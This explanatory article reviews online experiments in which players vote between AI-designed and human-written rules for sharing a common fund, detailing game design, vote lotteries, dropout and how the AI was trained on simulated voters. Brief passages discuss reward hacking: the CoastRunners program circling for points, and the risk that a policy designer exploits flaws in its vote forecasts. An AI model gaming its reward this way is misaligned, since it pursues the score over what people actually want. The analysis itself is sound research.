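# Online Games in Which People Vote on AI-Designed Policies: Methods, Findings and Limits of Majority Vote

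## What are these experiments meant to find out?

Since 2022, researchers have run online experiments in which an AI system designs a rule for sharing money among the players of a game, and the players vote for that rule or a rival, usually one written by people. The rule, called a policy, determines what each player gets back from a common fund, given what the players contribute to it. The experiments are part of research on value alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose behaviour fits what people value. The first appeared in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues from the AI company DeepMind and three British universities.

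Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides value alignment into a technical problem and a normative one. The technical problem is getting a machine to act reliably on the values its builders choose, which would be hard even if everyone wanted the same thing. The normative problem is choosing those values. Because people's moral beliefs differ so widely, Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose values rather than trying to find the one true moral theory and program it in.

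The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions three ways developers can handle disagreement: have the system decline contested requests, match it to the median view in a sample of people, or tailor it to each user. Its example of a contested request is a user who asks how to contribute to a family discussion about a terminally ill, comatose uncle. People disagree about what compassion requires there, and no system can fit all of their preferences equally well. People may also agree less than they appear to. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyzed a dataset of people's preferences about chatbots, found that nearly everyone values truthfulness but that people mean different things by it. It concludes that a single "aligned" model, trained on everybody's pooled ratings, rests on an illusion of consensus.

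Koster and colleagues proposed to handle the disagreement the way many societies already do, by holding a vote. In their approach, which they named Democratic AI, people experience two rival policies with real money at stake and then vote between them. The researchers train an AI system to design a policy that wins these votes, then test the policy on people who had no part in the training. In their tests, the AI-designed policy got more votes overall than each of the policies written by people.

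Koster and colleagues find this approach attractive because researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, no longer have to choose the goal themselves. This is only partly true, because researchers still decide whom to sample and how to add up the preferences, as Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deep mechanism design*, a review by several of the same people.

### Why sharing money is a hard case

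The team chose to study how a group should divide the money it makes together, a question people have long disagreed about.

Suppose four people each hold ten coins. Whatever they put into a common fund grows by 60 per cent and is then divided equally among them. If all four put in everything, each ends with 16 coins. If one player keeps her ten coins while the other three put in all of theirs, she ends with 22 and they end with 12. She earns more by keeping her money whatever the others do, because each coin she puts in brings her back only 0.4 of a coin. If all four reason this way, the fund stays empty and everyone ends with ten coins. Economists call a situation where each person's interest conflicts with the group's a social dilemma, and they call living off other people's contributions free riding. As is usual in such games, Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over successive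 rounds when the fund was shared equally.

One solution is to pay players back in proportion to what they put in. Each coin contributed then returns 1.6 coins to its owner, so players have no reason to hold any back. But if one player receives ten coins a round and another receives two, and both contribute everything, they end up with 16 and 3.2 coins, and the gap between them grows from 8 coins to 12.8. Another solution is to pay players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, so that two coins out of two count for as much as ten out of ten. That helps the poorer players at the richer one's expense, and the richer one may respond by giving less. In the 2022 data, the players who received the most coins did contribute less under this rule when the others in their group were worse off.

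All of these positions are familiar from arguments about taxes, and each has a principle behind it. A policy can lose votes if it lets the fund collapse, produces very unequal payouts, or takes so much from the richest player that she stops contributing.

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules for situations like this so that self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. A textbook success is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a rational bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her. Such results depend on assumptions, though. In *HCMD-zero*, a DeepMind follow-up to the first experiments, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) object that the field often assumes participants behave rationally, and that the designer often picks the goal arbitrarily, without regard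 to what participants would prefer.

Democratic AI replaces the designer's ingenuity with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network, which can represent far more complicated rules than a person would write by hand. A poorly chosen reward can lead to unintended behaviour. Gabriel gives the example of a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which a program trained to maximise its score went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Koster and colleagues used the number of votes as the reward.

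### Why not just ask people?

A survey would be cheaper, but it would collect stated preferences (what people say they want) rather than revealed preferences (what their behaviour shows they want). Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the two don't always match. For example, a person can tell a pollster that she believes in equal shares and then keep all the coins for herself.

People's behaviour may also be a poor guide to what they really want or deserve. *Position* (2024), a paper on the relation between people and AI systems, lists some standard difficulties: people prefer things that harm them, have preferences about how other people should behave, and adapt their wants to their circumstances.

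The vote in these experiments falls somewhere between a stated and a revealed preference. In the announcement that accompanied the 2022 paper, Koster and colleagues call the votes "stated preferences", which is reasonable because voters declare a choice. But the vote also affects which policy the group plays under next, for money, so a careless vote can reduce the voter's earnings. Balaguer and colleagues say participants had "skin in the game", though the stakes were small. The 2022 study paid up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes.

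The stronger reason for using a game is that some policies are too complicated to ask people about. When all four players hold ten coins, each can contribute from 0 to 10, so a single round has 11⁴, or 14,641, possible combinations of contributions. Researchers could not ask people how they would like the fund shared out in every case. Balaguer and colleagues give this as their reason for having people try two policies and say which they would rather have again.

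Having people play under a policy also avoids the problem of how to describe it. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes choose differently when they learn about options from a description rather than from experience, and that the results would probably depend on which description the researcher wrote. They leave open whether the same policies would have fared differently if someone had explained them.

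The method has significant drawbacks. Voters can only choose between two policies. They can't give their reasons, show how strongly they feel, or say that they would have preferred something else. They have also seen only the parts of a policy that their own group triggered. If nobody in the group held back coins, for example, they didn't see how the policy treats free riders. A survey could ask about that and about actual taxes, whereas the game uses coins and three strangers as a substitute for taxes. The players also don't debate before they vote. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leadership.

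People can also be wrong about what they ought to want, and better data would not fix that. Gabriel therefore concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". Koster and colleagues set out to test only whether an AI system can design a policy that groups of paid players measurably prefer.

### A goal chosen by researchers, or a goal chosen by voters

The vote replaces a goal that researchers had chosen themselves in an earlier project. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated economy in which software agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses, while another program sets their income taxes. All of them learn by reinforcement learning. The agents learn to earn as much as they can for as little labour as possible, and the tax-setter learns to maximise a score chosen by the researchers. That score is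 productivity multiplied by equality, with equality derived from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of how unevenly income is spread. An economy that produces 100 units with an equality of 0.5 therefore scores 50, while one that produces 80 with an equality of 0.7 scores 56. In the simulations, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than taxes set by a well-known formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

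Multiplying equality by productivity is a defensible way to score a tax policy, but not the only one. In the journal version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) also scored policies by an average of the agents' wellbeing that gives more weight to those with low incomes. The Saez taxes always did better than a stylised version of the US federal income tax on this score, but often did worse on equality times productivity. Which tax came out ahead could therefore depend on the score the researchers chose. If votes are the score, researchers do not have to decide in advance how much lost output a gain in equality is worth.

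Both projects used simulation as well as real people. Koster and colleagues trained their AI in simulation because training it on live players would have taken too long and cost too much. Their virtual players were neural networks trained to imitate how human participants had played, and the votes in training were predictions of how people would vote. Zheng and colleagues' agents instead learned from scratch to serve their own interest, without imitating anyone. In the 2020 version of the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues also tried a learned tax policy, without recalibrating it, on paid participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. It balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez taxes did.

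Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that the public would accept such taxes. They write that marginal rates in the original study exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. But the simulated government hands the revenue back in equal shares, so a low earner can face a high rate and still come out ahead. In one of the 2022 simulations, transfers from the most skilled builder to everybody else were 46 per cent larger than under the comparison taxes. The score did not measure whether low earners would have voted for these larger transfers.

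Later work did not move steadily towards voting. Koster and colleagues released *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* as a preprint in January 2022 and in a journal that July. *HCMD-zero*, from the same year, also used votes but trained the AI in elections against copies of itself, so the researchers did not have to supply a rival policy for it to practise against. In March 2025, some of the same researchers went back to choosing the goal themselves. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues used a different game, in which the common pool can run out, and trained a network to maximise the players' total earnings.

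After studying what the network had learned, the researchers wrote a much simpler policy that imitated it. In their third experiment, players earned more in total under a retrained version of the network than under the simple policy, but the money was spread less equally. They still rated the simple policy fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again. The comparison is not quite fair, because it relies on questionnaire answers and the researchers had explained how the simple policy worked but told the other groups only the network's goal. Still, it suggests that the policy that makes a group richest may not be the one its members like best. If so, it matters which of the two goals the AI is trained on.

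Later research has also studied allocation without a vote. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) uses simulated networks and involves the same tension as the four-player coin game. Purely equal allocation can weaken the incentive to contribute, while purely proportional allocation can trap the poorest participants.

### What the researchers do not claim

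None of these teams proposes to let an AI system govern. Koster and colleagues write that their results do not imply support for "AI government", meaning autonomous systems that make policy decisions without human intervention. They present Democratic AI as a research method for finding policies that might be beneficial, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". They distinguish developing a policy from implementing it, which they leave to elected representatives. Zheng and colleagues say that the conclusions from their simulated economy are not meant for use in the real world, and in 2025 Tacchetti and colleagues wrote that the whole field was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage.

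The distinction between developing and implementing a policy protects people only if their representatives can understand the policy they are given. Koster and colleagues tried to make their 2022 network's policy understandable by giving the network no memory of earlier rounds, which kept the policy simple enough to draw as a two-dimensional chart. The researchers went further with the simple policy of 2025, working out what the network was doing and then writing the rule themselves. Koster and colleagues describe this as machine learning "informing, rather than replacing, human policymakers".

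## How is the game played and the vote taken?

Koster and colleagues held each vote between two policies near the end of a live session played by four strangers. In every vote they report, one of the policies was the AI-designed Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism (HCRM).

### Getting four people into a game

The researchers recruited players over about eight months from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do short tasks for pay, and advertised to users in the UK and the US. The first three experiments had 4,776 participants, but the paper's figures for the separate experiments (756, 2,508 and 736) add up to only 4,000. The difference of 776 equals the number of votes in the contest against equal sharing, so the 2,508 probably leaves those players out. The team used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part twice, but it collected no identifying information,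 so it could not be sure that every participant was a different person.

People who accepted the task followed a link to a lobby, an online waiting room where the software grouped them with three others to play live. Each player had two minutes to respond to a screen, or four minutes for the vote, with a visible timer. The game moved on only when all four had finished. Players who ran out of time got a warning. If it happened again, the software replaced them with a bot that made random choices. The researchers excluded games with missing data from their analysis. The vote totals in the first four contests (776, 740, 1,744 and 736) are all divisible by four, which is consistent with counting only complete groups.

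In each group, one person was the head player and received 10 coins every round. The three tail players all received the same number of coins, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the group. The software assigned these roles at random, and each player's endowment stayed the same for the whole session.

Players earned a base payment plus a bonus that depended on how many coins they made. A group with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 received 16 coins a round, while a group with 10 each received 40. At a single exchange rate, the poorer group would have played for much less money, making it hard to tell whether inequality or low stakes had changed its members' behaviour. The researchers therefore made coins worth more in groups that received fewer. This equalised the stakes between groups on average, but not within a group, where the head player still had more coins to play with than the others.

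### The 34 rounds

Players read instructions and tried a demonstration round before starting the game. In each round they put each coin into either a "project", the common fund, or a "private account", where they kept it but it didn't grow. Nobody could see the others' choices until all four players had submitted them. The screen then showed each player's contribution, return from the fund and overall earnings. Players appeared only as icons, so everyone could see that someone was free riding but not who it was.

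In the first ten rounds, all four players received equal shares of the fund. Koster and colleagues included these rounds partly to show players that a social dilemma could arise. The rounds also made equal sharing the baseline to which players compared later policies, which may have affected their votes.

At the end of the practice block, players learned that they would vote between two policies, called "referees" on screen, so they had a reason to pay attention to how each one treated people. They then played ten rounds under each. The referees were labelled A and B, each with its own colour and symbol, and players received no explanation of how either one worked.

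Some groups played under HCRM first and others under its rival first, a method called counterbalancing. People get better at a game, get tired of it, and may remember the last ten rounds more clearly than the ten before, so if HCRM had always come second, some players might have voted for it because of the order. The study's first experiment did not counterbalance the order, but the researchers used it only to compare contributions and reported no votes from it.

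In a later experiment, HCRM's rival was a trained person who divided up the fund by hand in every round. A program can do this instantly, so players might have preferred HCRM just because it let them finish sooner and earn more per hour. To prevent this, the researchers delayed HCRM's responses by times sampled from people's response times in a pilot. HCRM ended up slower than the human referees, averaging 40 seconds to their 33, according to the study's preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*.

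Players voted after the two blocks, then answered seven debriefing questions with either A or B. They said which referee would lead to everyone doing better, which to themselves doing better, and which to the majority doing better. They also said which was fairer, better at encouraging collaboration, more lenient, and more transparent or predictable. Because these questions came after the vote, they could not influence it by prompting people to think about fairness. The session ended with four bonus rounds under one of the two policies.

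### The baseline policies and a worked round

Each group in the main experiment compared HCRM with one of three baseline policies. In the formulas below, *c* is a player's contribution, *e* is that player's endowment, and *C* is the total contribution of all four players. The fund is 1.6 × *C*, and each policy pays out all of it.

- **Strict egalitarian**: everyone gets the same, so the payout is 1.6 × *C* ÷ 4.
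- **Libertarian**: everyone gets back what they put in, plus the growth, so the payout is 1.6 × *c*.
- **Liberal egalitarian**: players get paid for the share of their endowment that they gave. If *s* = *c* ÷ *e* is a player's share and *S* is the sum of the four shares, the payout is 1.6 × *C* × *s* ÷ *S*.

The liberal egalitarian policy is based on the idea that people should answer for their choices but not for how much they started with. Simulations suggested that it would be the hardest of the three to beat, so the researchers expected a closer result and recruited more people for that contest. They set the numbers in advance so that the results couldn't influence how many players they recruited.

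Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and the players contribute 5, 4, 2 and 0. Their 11 coins grow to 17.6 in the fund. The shares of their endowments they gave are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. The table shows what each player gets from the fund and, after the arrow, the player's total including the coins they kept.

| | Head player | Tail player 1 | Tail player 2 | Tail player 3 |
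|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contributed | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Kept | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 → 9.4 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 4.4 → 6.4 | 4.4 → 8.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 → 13.0 | 6.4 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.2 | 0 → 4.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.4 → 9.4 | 8.8 → 8.8 | 4.4 → 6.4 | 0 → 4.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian policy, the tail player who gave nothing ends with 8.4 coins, nearly twice as many as the one who gave everything. If the free rider had contributed all four coins, they would have ended with 6. Under the other two policies, the free rider gets nothing from the fund and ends with 4 coins. Contributing everything would have raised that total to 6.4 under the libertarian policy or 8 under the liberal egalitarian policy.

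Equal sharing rewards free riding, and the liberal egalitarian policy can too if the free rider is rich. Suppose the three tail players each contribute everything they have. If the head player does the same, the policy divides the fund equally, because all four have given their full share. With tail endowments of 4, the head player gets 22 × 1.6 ÷ 4 = 8.8 coins, which is less than the 10 she could have had by keeping everything. With tail endowments of 2, she gets only 6.4. She does better by giving everything than by giving nothing only when the tail players have more than 5 coins each. When everyone has 10, she gets 16. This fits the first experiment by Koster and colleagues, in which poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this policy, while the contributions of head players in unequal groups stayed flat.

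In the worked round, the head player and the tail player who gave half earn the same under the liberal egalitarian policy as under equal sharing. Only the other two players have a personal stake in which policy the group uses, and each would earn more under a different one. If the four had contributed different amounts, different players could benefit from each policy, so how a policy does in a vote depends partly on how people play.

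The three baselines belong to a larger family of policies that Koster and colleagues call the "ideological manifold". Two numbers between 0 and 1 pick out a member of it. The first, *w*, sets how much a player's payout depends on her own contribution and how much on the average contribution of the other three. The second, *v*, sets how far the policy counts shares of endowment instead of coins. The payout is

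*v* × [1.6 × (*C* ÷ *S*) × (*w* × own share + (1 − *w*) × others' average share)] + (1 − *v*) × [1.6 × (*w* × own coins + (1 − *w*) × others' average coins)].

Setting *w* to 1 and *v* to 0 gives the libertarian policy, and setting both to 1 gives the liberal egalitarian one. With *w* at one quarter, a player's own contribution counts as much as each of the others', so everyone gets an equal share whatever *v* is. The family also includes policies that hardly anyone would defend, such as the one with both numbers at 0, which pays players only for what others contribute. In the worked round, it would give the free rider 5.9 coins, the largest payout of the four. The researchers could search this family for a stronger opponent than the three policies drawn from political philosophy.

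### The ballot

On the voting screen, players chose between the two referees and then confirmed their choice. According to the preprint, the screen emphasised that this choice would affect their chance of playing the last rounds with the referee they picked.

Each policy's chance of being used in the bonus rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so a three-to-one majority did not guarantee the result. If all four players voted for HCRM, they played under HCRM. If three did, they had a 75 per cent chance of playing under it and a 25 per cent chance of playing under its rival. A two–two split gave each policy an even chance.

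The game uses this lottery so that every vote counts the same. Each vote for a policy raises its chances by 25 percentage points, whatever the other three players do. Under majority rule, the fourth vote makes no difference if the other three already agree. Koster and colleagues conclude that their rule left no opportunity for strategic voting, which means voting against one's true preference to get a better result.

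Koster and colleagues nevertheless call the contest a "majoritarian election". They mean a majority of all individual votes, pooled across groups, which may not match what most groups wanted. For example, if all four players vote for HCRM in four of ten groups, and only one player does in each of the other six, HCRM wins 22 of the 40 votes (55 per cent) but loses in six groups.

The lottery also makes each vote worth little, so a player could vote on principle and give up very few coins. In the worked round, the tail player who gave everything was left with 6.4 coins under the libertarian policy and 8.8 under the liberal egalitarian one. If she were choosing between these two, the difference over four bonus rounds would be 9.6 coins. Her vote shifts the chance of getting the better policy by 25 percentage points, so voting for it is worth 2.4 coins to her on average. That would be about 1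 per cent of her earnings in the session if every round went the same way.

The follow-up study, *HCMD-zero*, did use majority rule. Balaguer and colleagues describe a game with three stages of ten rounds each. Players try one policy in the first stage and another in the second, then play the third under whichever got more votes. The vote therefore decides the policy for ten rounds, whereas in the earlier study it influenced only four. Four voters can tie, and Balaguer and colleagues don't say in their description of the game what happened when they did. The two studies' vote shares come from slightly different ballots, but both measure how often people picked the AI-designed policy over a rival.

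### What it costs to play live

One person leaving a live game can spoil the data of the whole group, whereas a survey loses only one response when someone quits halfway. This was common in the pilot sessions for the 2022 study. According to the preprint, the pilot data used to train the AI contained 4,809 ten-round blocks, of which only 2,491 (52 per cent) still had all four people.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. *Conducting interactive experiments online* (Arechar, Gächter and Molleman, 2017) describes a very similar game on Mechanical Turk, in which four players have a fund that grows by 60 per cent and is split equally. Sessions lasted 28 minutes on average. Of the people who passed the comprehension questions, 11 per cent never got into a group because too few others were waiting. Of those who started playing, 18 per cent dropped out, and only 53 per cent of groups finished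 with all four members.

If those 18 per cent had left independently of one another, even fewer groups, about 45 per cent, would have stayed intact. But people were much more likely to leave just after someone else in their group had left. Arechar and colleagues attribute this to "cascading inattention", in which everyone has to wait for the missing player and some of them stop paying attention and leave too. Departures can also end the game for people who would have stayed. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), an experiment with ten-round games, 233 people left before the last round, 149 of them because another member of their group had dropped out.

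Researchers have several ways to reduce the problems of assembling live groups and keeping participants active. For a market experiment with groups of seven, *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) describes messaging participants at least a day ahead and posting the link at the exact time announced. Where possible, the software waited until ten people were present before forming a group, and it sent people away with a fixed fee after 20 minutes. Even so, 16.2 per cent of eligible participants could not get a place. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) presents a free platform for live group experiments that lets researchers see who has become inactive, send them an attention check, and remove or replace anyone who doesn't respond.

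Replacing people with bots, as Koster and colleagues did, is more controversial. Arechar and colleagues instead let the remaining players continue in a smaller group. They argue that people may behave differently when responding to a computer's decisions, that not telling them about the bots is deceptive, and that bots can affect even groups without any, since players can't know whether the others are real. Koster and colleagues left most incomplete games out of the analysis, which deals with changes in behavior in response to bots but not with players' doubts about whether the others are real. The exception was the experiment with human referees, where they counted the votes from all 61 games, although 18 had fewer than four votes. HCRM's vote share was about the same in the 43 complete games alone.

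Excluding incomplete games could also bias the vote. Suppose a player dislikes a policy so much that she closes the browser. Her vote against it is lost, and so are the votes of the other three players in her game. If one policy drives more people away than the other, it will look more popular than it is.

The evidence on this is fairly reassuring, though none of it comes from votes. Arechar and colleagues found that people's earnings and contributions did not predict whether they dropped out, and that dropout was no more common when players could punish each other. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), the researchers discarded a game if more than 18 per cent of the intended players left the lobby before it began. A stricter rule that also counted people who left later would have cut the number of games from 335 to 318 in one set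 and from 417 to 382 in another, but average contributions would have been the same to the nearest percentage point. In a group of four, one dropout is 25 per cent, so the stricter rule would work the same way as the one in the 2022 study.

Arechar and colleagues spent $47.32 on each usable group online, compared with $80.08 for one in a university laboratory. The four members of an online group earned about $27 between them, and much of the rest presumably went on platform fees and on people whose data the researchers could not use. Balaguer and colleagues paid their 1,656 participants an average of $18 an hour and put the total cost of their study at about $40,000.

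Training HCRM on live players would have cost far more, about $240 million at $47.32 a group. The training took 10,000 steps, each using the equivalent of 512 groups playing under two policies.

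## How is an AI trained to design a policy that wins votes?

Koster and colleagues avoided that problem by training in a loop. They trained virtual players on games between real participants, then trained a second network, the policy designer, to win the virtual players' votes. They tested the resulting policy in games with new people, used the data to improve the virtual players, and trained the designer again. The final virtual players therefore learned partly from games people played under earlier versions of HCRM.

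The policy designer never dealt with a real voter, which makes the quality of the vote forecasts the weak point of the method.

### Imitating the players

A virtual player is a recurrent neural network that predicts how many coins a person will contribute in the next round. It receives 16 numbers, four for each member of the group: the member's endowment, last contribution, last contribution as a fraction of endowment, and last payout. Because the network is recurrent, it carries a summary of earlier rounds forward, so its prediction can depend on the whole history of the game. It outputs 11 probabilities, one for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins, with any contribution larger than the player's endowment ruled out.

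Training penalized the network for giving a low probability to the contribution a person actually made. The 30,000 rounds of adjustment took less than six hours on ordinary processors and gave the researchers a simulated player they could run as many times as they liked.

Many of the pilot games used different endowments from the final experiments. According to *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the largest set, 1,271 of the 4,809 blocks, had endowments of 10, 5, 4 and 3, and only 322 had endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2. The researchers therefore checked the virtual players against games by 384 new people, under conditions close to the final experiments. These games included groups with tail endowments of 6 and 8, which the training data lacked. But the researchers also used these games to choose the network's size and settings, so the check was not fully independent.

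### Predicting the vote

The virtual players' votes came from a formula. In pilot sessions, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much she got from the fund relative to her endowment. For each policy, the researchers divided a player's payout by her endowment in every round and added up the ten results. If *d* is the total under policy A minus the total under policy B, the formula is

probability of voting for A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.4 × *d*)).

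This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If both policies pay the same, the player is equally likely to vote for either. She votes for A with a probability of 80 per cent if it pays her one endowment more over the ten rounds, and 94 per cent if it pays her two more. The 1.4 sets how steep the curve is. Koster and colleagues chose this value themselves, but report that a wide range of values led to similar policies.

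Dividing by the endowment means that it takes fewer coins to win a poorer player's vote. One extra coin is half the endowment of a player who receives 2 coins a round, but only a tenth of the head player's. When a vote is close to even, the coin changes the poorer player's probability five times as much. There are also three tail players and only one head player, so the policy designer has a strong incentive to favour the tail players. The risk that the virtual head player, who has the most coins to contribute, will stop contributing if the policy treats her badly is mainly what limits this incentive.

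The formula also ignores the coins players keep. Suppose a head player contributes all ten coins in one round under policy A and gets ten back, but keeps all ten under policy B. She earns the same under both policies, but if the two games are otherwise identical, the formula gives her an 80 per cent chance of voting for A. A policy can therefore gain predicted votes by moving more coins through the fund, even if no player earns more.

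### Training the policy designer

In each round, the policy designer receives the endowment, contribution and fraction contributed for all four players. It outputs the players' shares of the fund as four positive numbers that add up to 1. It has no memory of earlier rounds, so a player who free rides for nine rounds and then contributes everything gets the same payout in the tenth round as someone who contributed everything all along, provided the others' contributions in that round are the same.

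The designer is a graph network, a type of neural network that represents the players as points with connections between them. It applies the same calculation to every point and every connection. If two players swapped seats, their payouts would swap too, so the policy can favour one player over another only because of what they have or contribute.

In each training step, the software simulated equal numbers of games under the designer's current policy and under a fixed rival, with tail endowments from 2 to 10 coins. It then paired the games and applied the voting formula to each of the four players, which gave 2,048 predicted votes. The designer's score was the expected number of votes per group, so a policy as popular as its rival would score 2 out of 4. The software then adjusted the network slightly to raise the score. After training, the researchers froze the network for the experiments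 with people.

To find the right direction, the software has to calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the votes. Part of the effect is direct, since players get different payouts for the same contributions. The software can calculate this part exactly because payouts change smoothly with the policy. The rest comes from players changing their contributions in later rounds. This part is harder to calculate because players contribute whole coins, so a contribution jumps from three coins to four.

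Koster and colleagues deal with this by looking at the probabilities of the contributions that the virtual players happened to make. If a game won more votes than average, the software adjusts the policy to make the contributions in that game more likely. If it won fewer, the software makes them less likely. The quantity whose slope the software follows is

*J* + *J*′ × Σ log *p*(*c*),

where *J* is the expected number of votes and *J*′ is the same number treated as a constant. The sum adds up the logarithm of the probability of each contribution *c*, for all four players in rounds 2 to 10. Round 1 drops out because nobody has seen the policy yet. The first term covers the direct effect and the second covers the change in contributions. Without the second term, the designer could not learn that taking too much from the head player eventually empties the fund.

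### Choosing a rival to train against

A policy trained against a weak rival might lose to a stronger one, so the researchers looked for the strongest rival in the "ideological manifold", the family of policies defined by *w* (how much a player's payout depends on her own contribution) and *v* (how far the policy measures contributions as fractions of endowment instead of in coins). They ran a round-robin tournament among policies from this family, in which virtual players voted between every pair.

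The preprint gives results for nine policies, with *w* and *v* each set to 0, ½ or 1. The liberal egalitarian policy won. It got 53.3 per cent of the votes against the libertarian policy and only 50.6 per cent against a policy halfway between the two. It got about 58 per cent against policies with *w* at ½ and about 65 per cent against those with *w* at 0. The virtual voters therefore cared much more about whether a policy paid players for their own contributions than about whether it measured those contributions in coins or as fractions.

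The researchers also checked for Condorcet cycles, in which policy A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. In a cycle, there would be no strongest rival to train against, and a policy that had learned to beat A might still lose to C. They found no cycles, but they checked only policies in the family they searched and votes cast by formula. The result does not rule out cycles when people vote or when policies outside that family, such as HCRM, are included.

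### The policy that came out

Like the liberal egalitarian policy it trained against, HCRM pays players mainly according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. But it gives almost nothing back to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. Someone who contributes 30 per cent of her coins gets half as much as someone who contributes 60 per cent under the liberal egalitarian policy, but would usually get much less than half as much under HCRM.

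This threshold can't be absolute, because the policy always divides the whole fund among the four players. Suppose each player has ten coins and contributes two. The network treats identical players identically, so each gets a quarter of the fund, or 3.2 coins. Contributing little is costly only when somebody else contributes more. According to the preprint, HCRM gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete with each other to contribute.

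Tacchetti and colleagues write that, in groups with equal endowments, the AI-designed policy overcompensated players for contributing. They suggest that this helped players, who didn't know how the policy worked, learn faster that contributing pays.

The researchers chart the policy in two-dimensional "beach plots". One axis shows the fraction the head player contributes, the other shows the average fraction the tail players contribute, and the colour shows how much of the fund goes to the head player. Because the plots average the tail players' contributions, they don't show what happens when one tail player free rides and the other two are generous. The preprint described HCRM as about as complex as the policies written by people. In the journal version, Koster and colleagues call it more complex but still possible to put into words.

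### Do the virtual voters vote like people?

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in this approach. Designing a good policy requires a good model of how people will respond to it, but training that model requires data from people who have played under the policy, and no one has yet. HCRM's virtual players had to predict how people would respond to payouts that no one in the data had experienced.

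The preprint gives HCRM's vote shares among both virtual players and people, so readers can check the result. The table shows the predicted share before the arrow and the real share after it, both in per cent.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 60.5 → 56.8 | 60.6 → 62.2 | 51.3 → 43.5 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 61.7 → 70.3 | 54.6 → 66.7 | 51.0 → 51.8 |
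| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 64.4 → 62.8 | 53.0 → 58.3 | 51.6 → 58.2 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 64.2 → 68.8 | 52.3 → 57.5 | 51.5 → 51.1 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 67.5 → 70.7 | 52.1 → 59.8 | 51.9 → 64.5 |

The predictions are off by about 5.5 percentage points on average. The predicted overall order of the rivals is correct, with strict egalitarian the easiest to beat and liberal egalitarian the hardest. The predicted winner is also correct in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but guessing HCRM every time would be equally accurate.

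An AI that optimises a flawed forecast may learn to exploit the flaws. If that had happened here, HCRM should have done worse with people than with virtual players. It did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, which is reassuring. The size of the predicted lead is not very informative, though, because it depends on the 1.4 in the voting formula. A steeper curve would have moved the predicted shares further from 50 per cent even if the payouts stayed the same.

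The predictions are least useful against the liberal egalitarian policy. They stay between 51 and 52 per cent whatever the endowments, while the real vote shares range from 43.5 to 64.5 per cent. The largest miss, 12.6 points in groups with equal endowments, is probably not due to chance. It is based on 372 votes from 93 groups, and the standard error would be only about 5 points even if all four members of every group had voted the same way. Under that cautious assumption, the 7.8-point miss in the most unequal groups could be due to chance. If it is not, the training rewarded a policy that most people in those groups liked less than its rival.

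The researchers also tested whether they needed human data to simulate play. They trained a second policy, the "rational mechanism", on simulated players who tried to earn more. Each player started with a random level of generosity, knew exactly how the policy worked, and after every round changed her contribution in whichever direction would increase her own earnings if the others kept theirs the same. These players voted by the same formula as before.

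In unequal groups, the resulting policy paid mainly the tail players and gave little to the head player. When real people played under it, the head players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. HCRM got more votes overall. With equal endowments, the two policies did about equally well. Imitating people therefore seems to matter most when a policy has to redistribute a rich player's money while keeping that player contributing.

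### Collecting new data as the policy changes

HCMD-zero, the follow-up method, deals with the paradox by testing the policy with people again each time it changes. Balaguer and colleagues started with a random policy. Groups played two ten-round games under it and voted for the one they preferred. Since the policy was the same both times, the games differed only because people behaved differently. The researchers used these differences to train a first model of how people play and vote. They then improved the policy in simulated elections against a copy of itself, tried the new version on new people, and repeated the process.

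The voting model in HCMD-zero learns from data what affects votes, whereas the earlier formula assumed it. The model scores each game with a weighted sum of 120 numbers, which are the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of the ten rounds. Each number has its own learned weight. The difference between two games' scores determines the probability of voting for each. The model can account for the coins a player keeps or what other players receive, if these affect votes. But because the score is a weighted sum, it cannot represent a dislike of inequality that applies whichever player is ahead.

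Balaguer and colleagues ran seven iterations, with 42 to 101 groups in each and 414 in total. They had about a quarter as many ten-round games as the earlier project. After each iteration, they held simulated elections between all the versions so far. They stopped after the seventh, when new versions no longer brought a meaningful gain.

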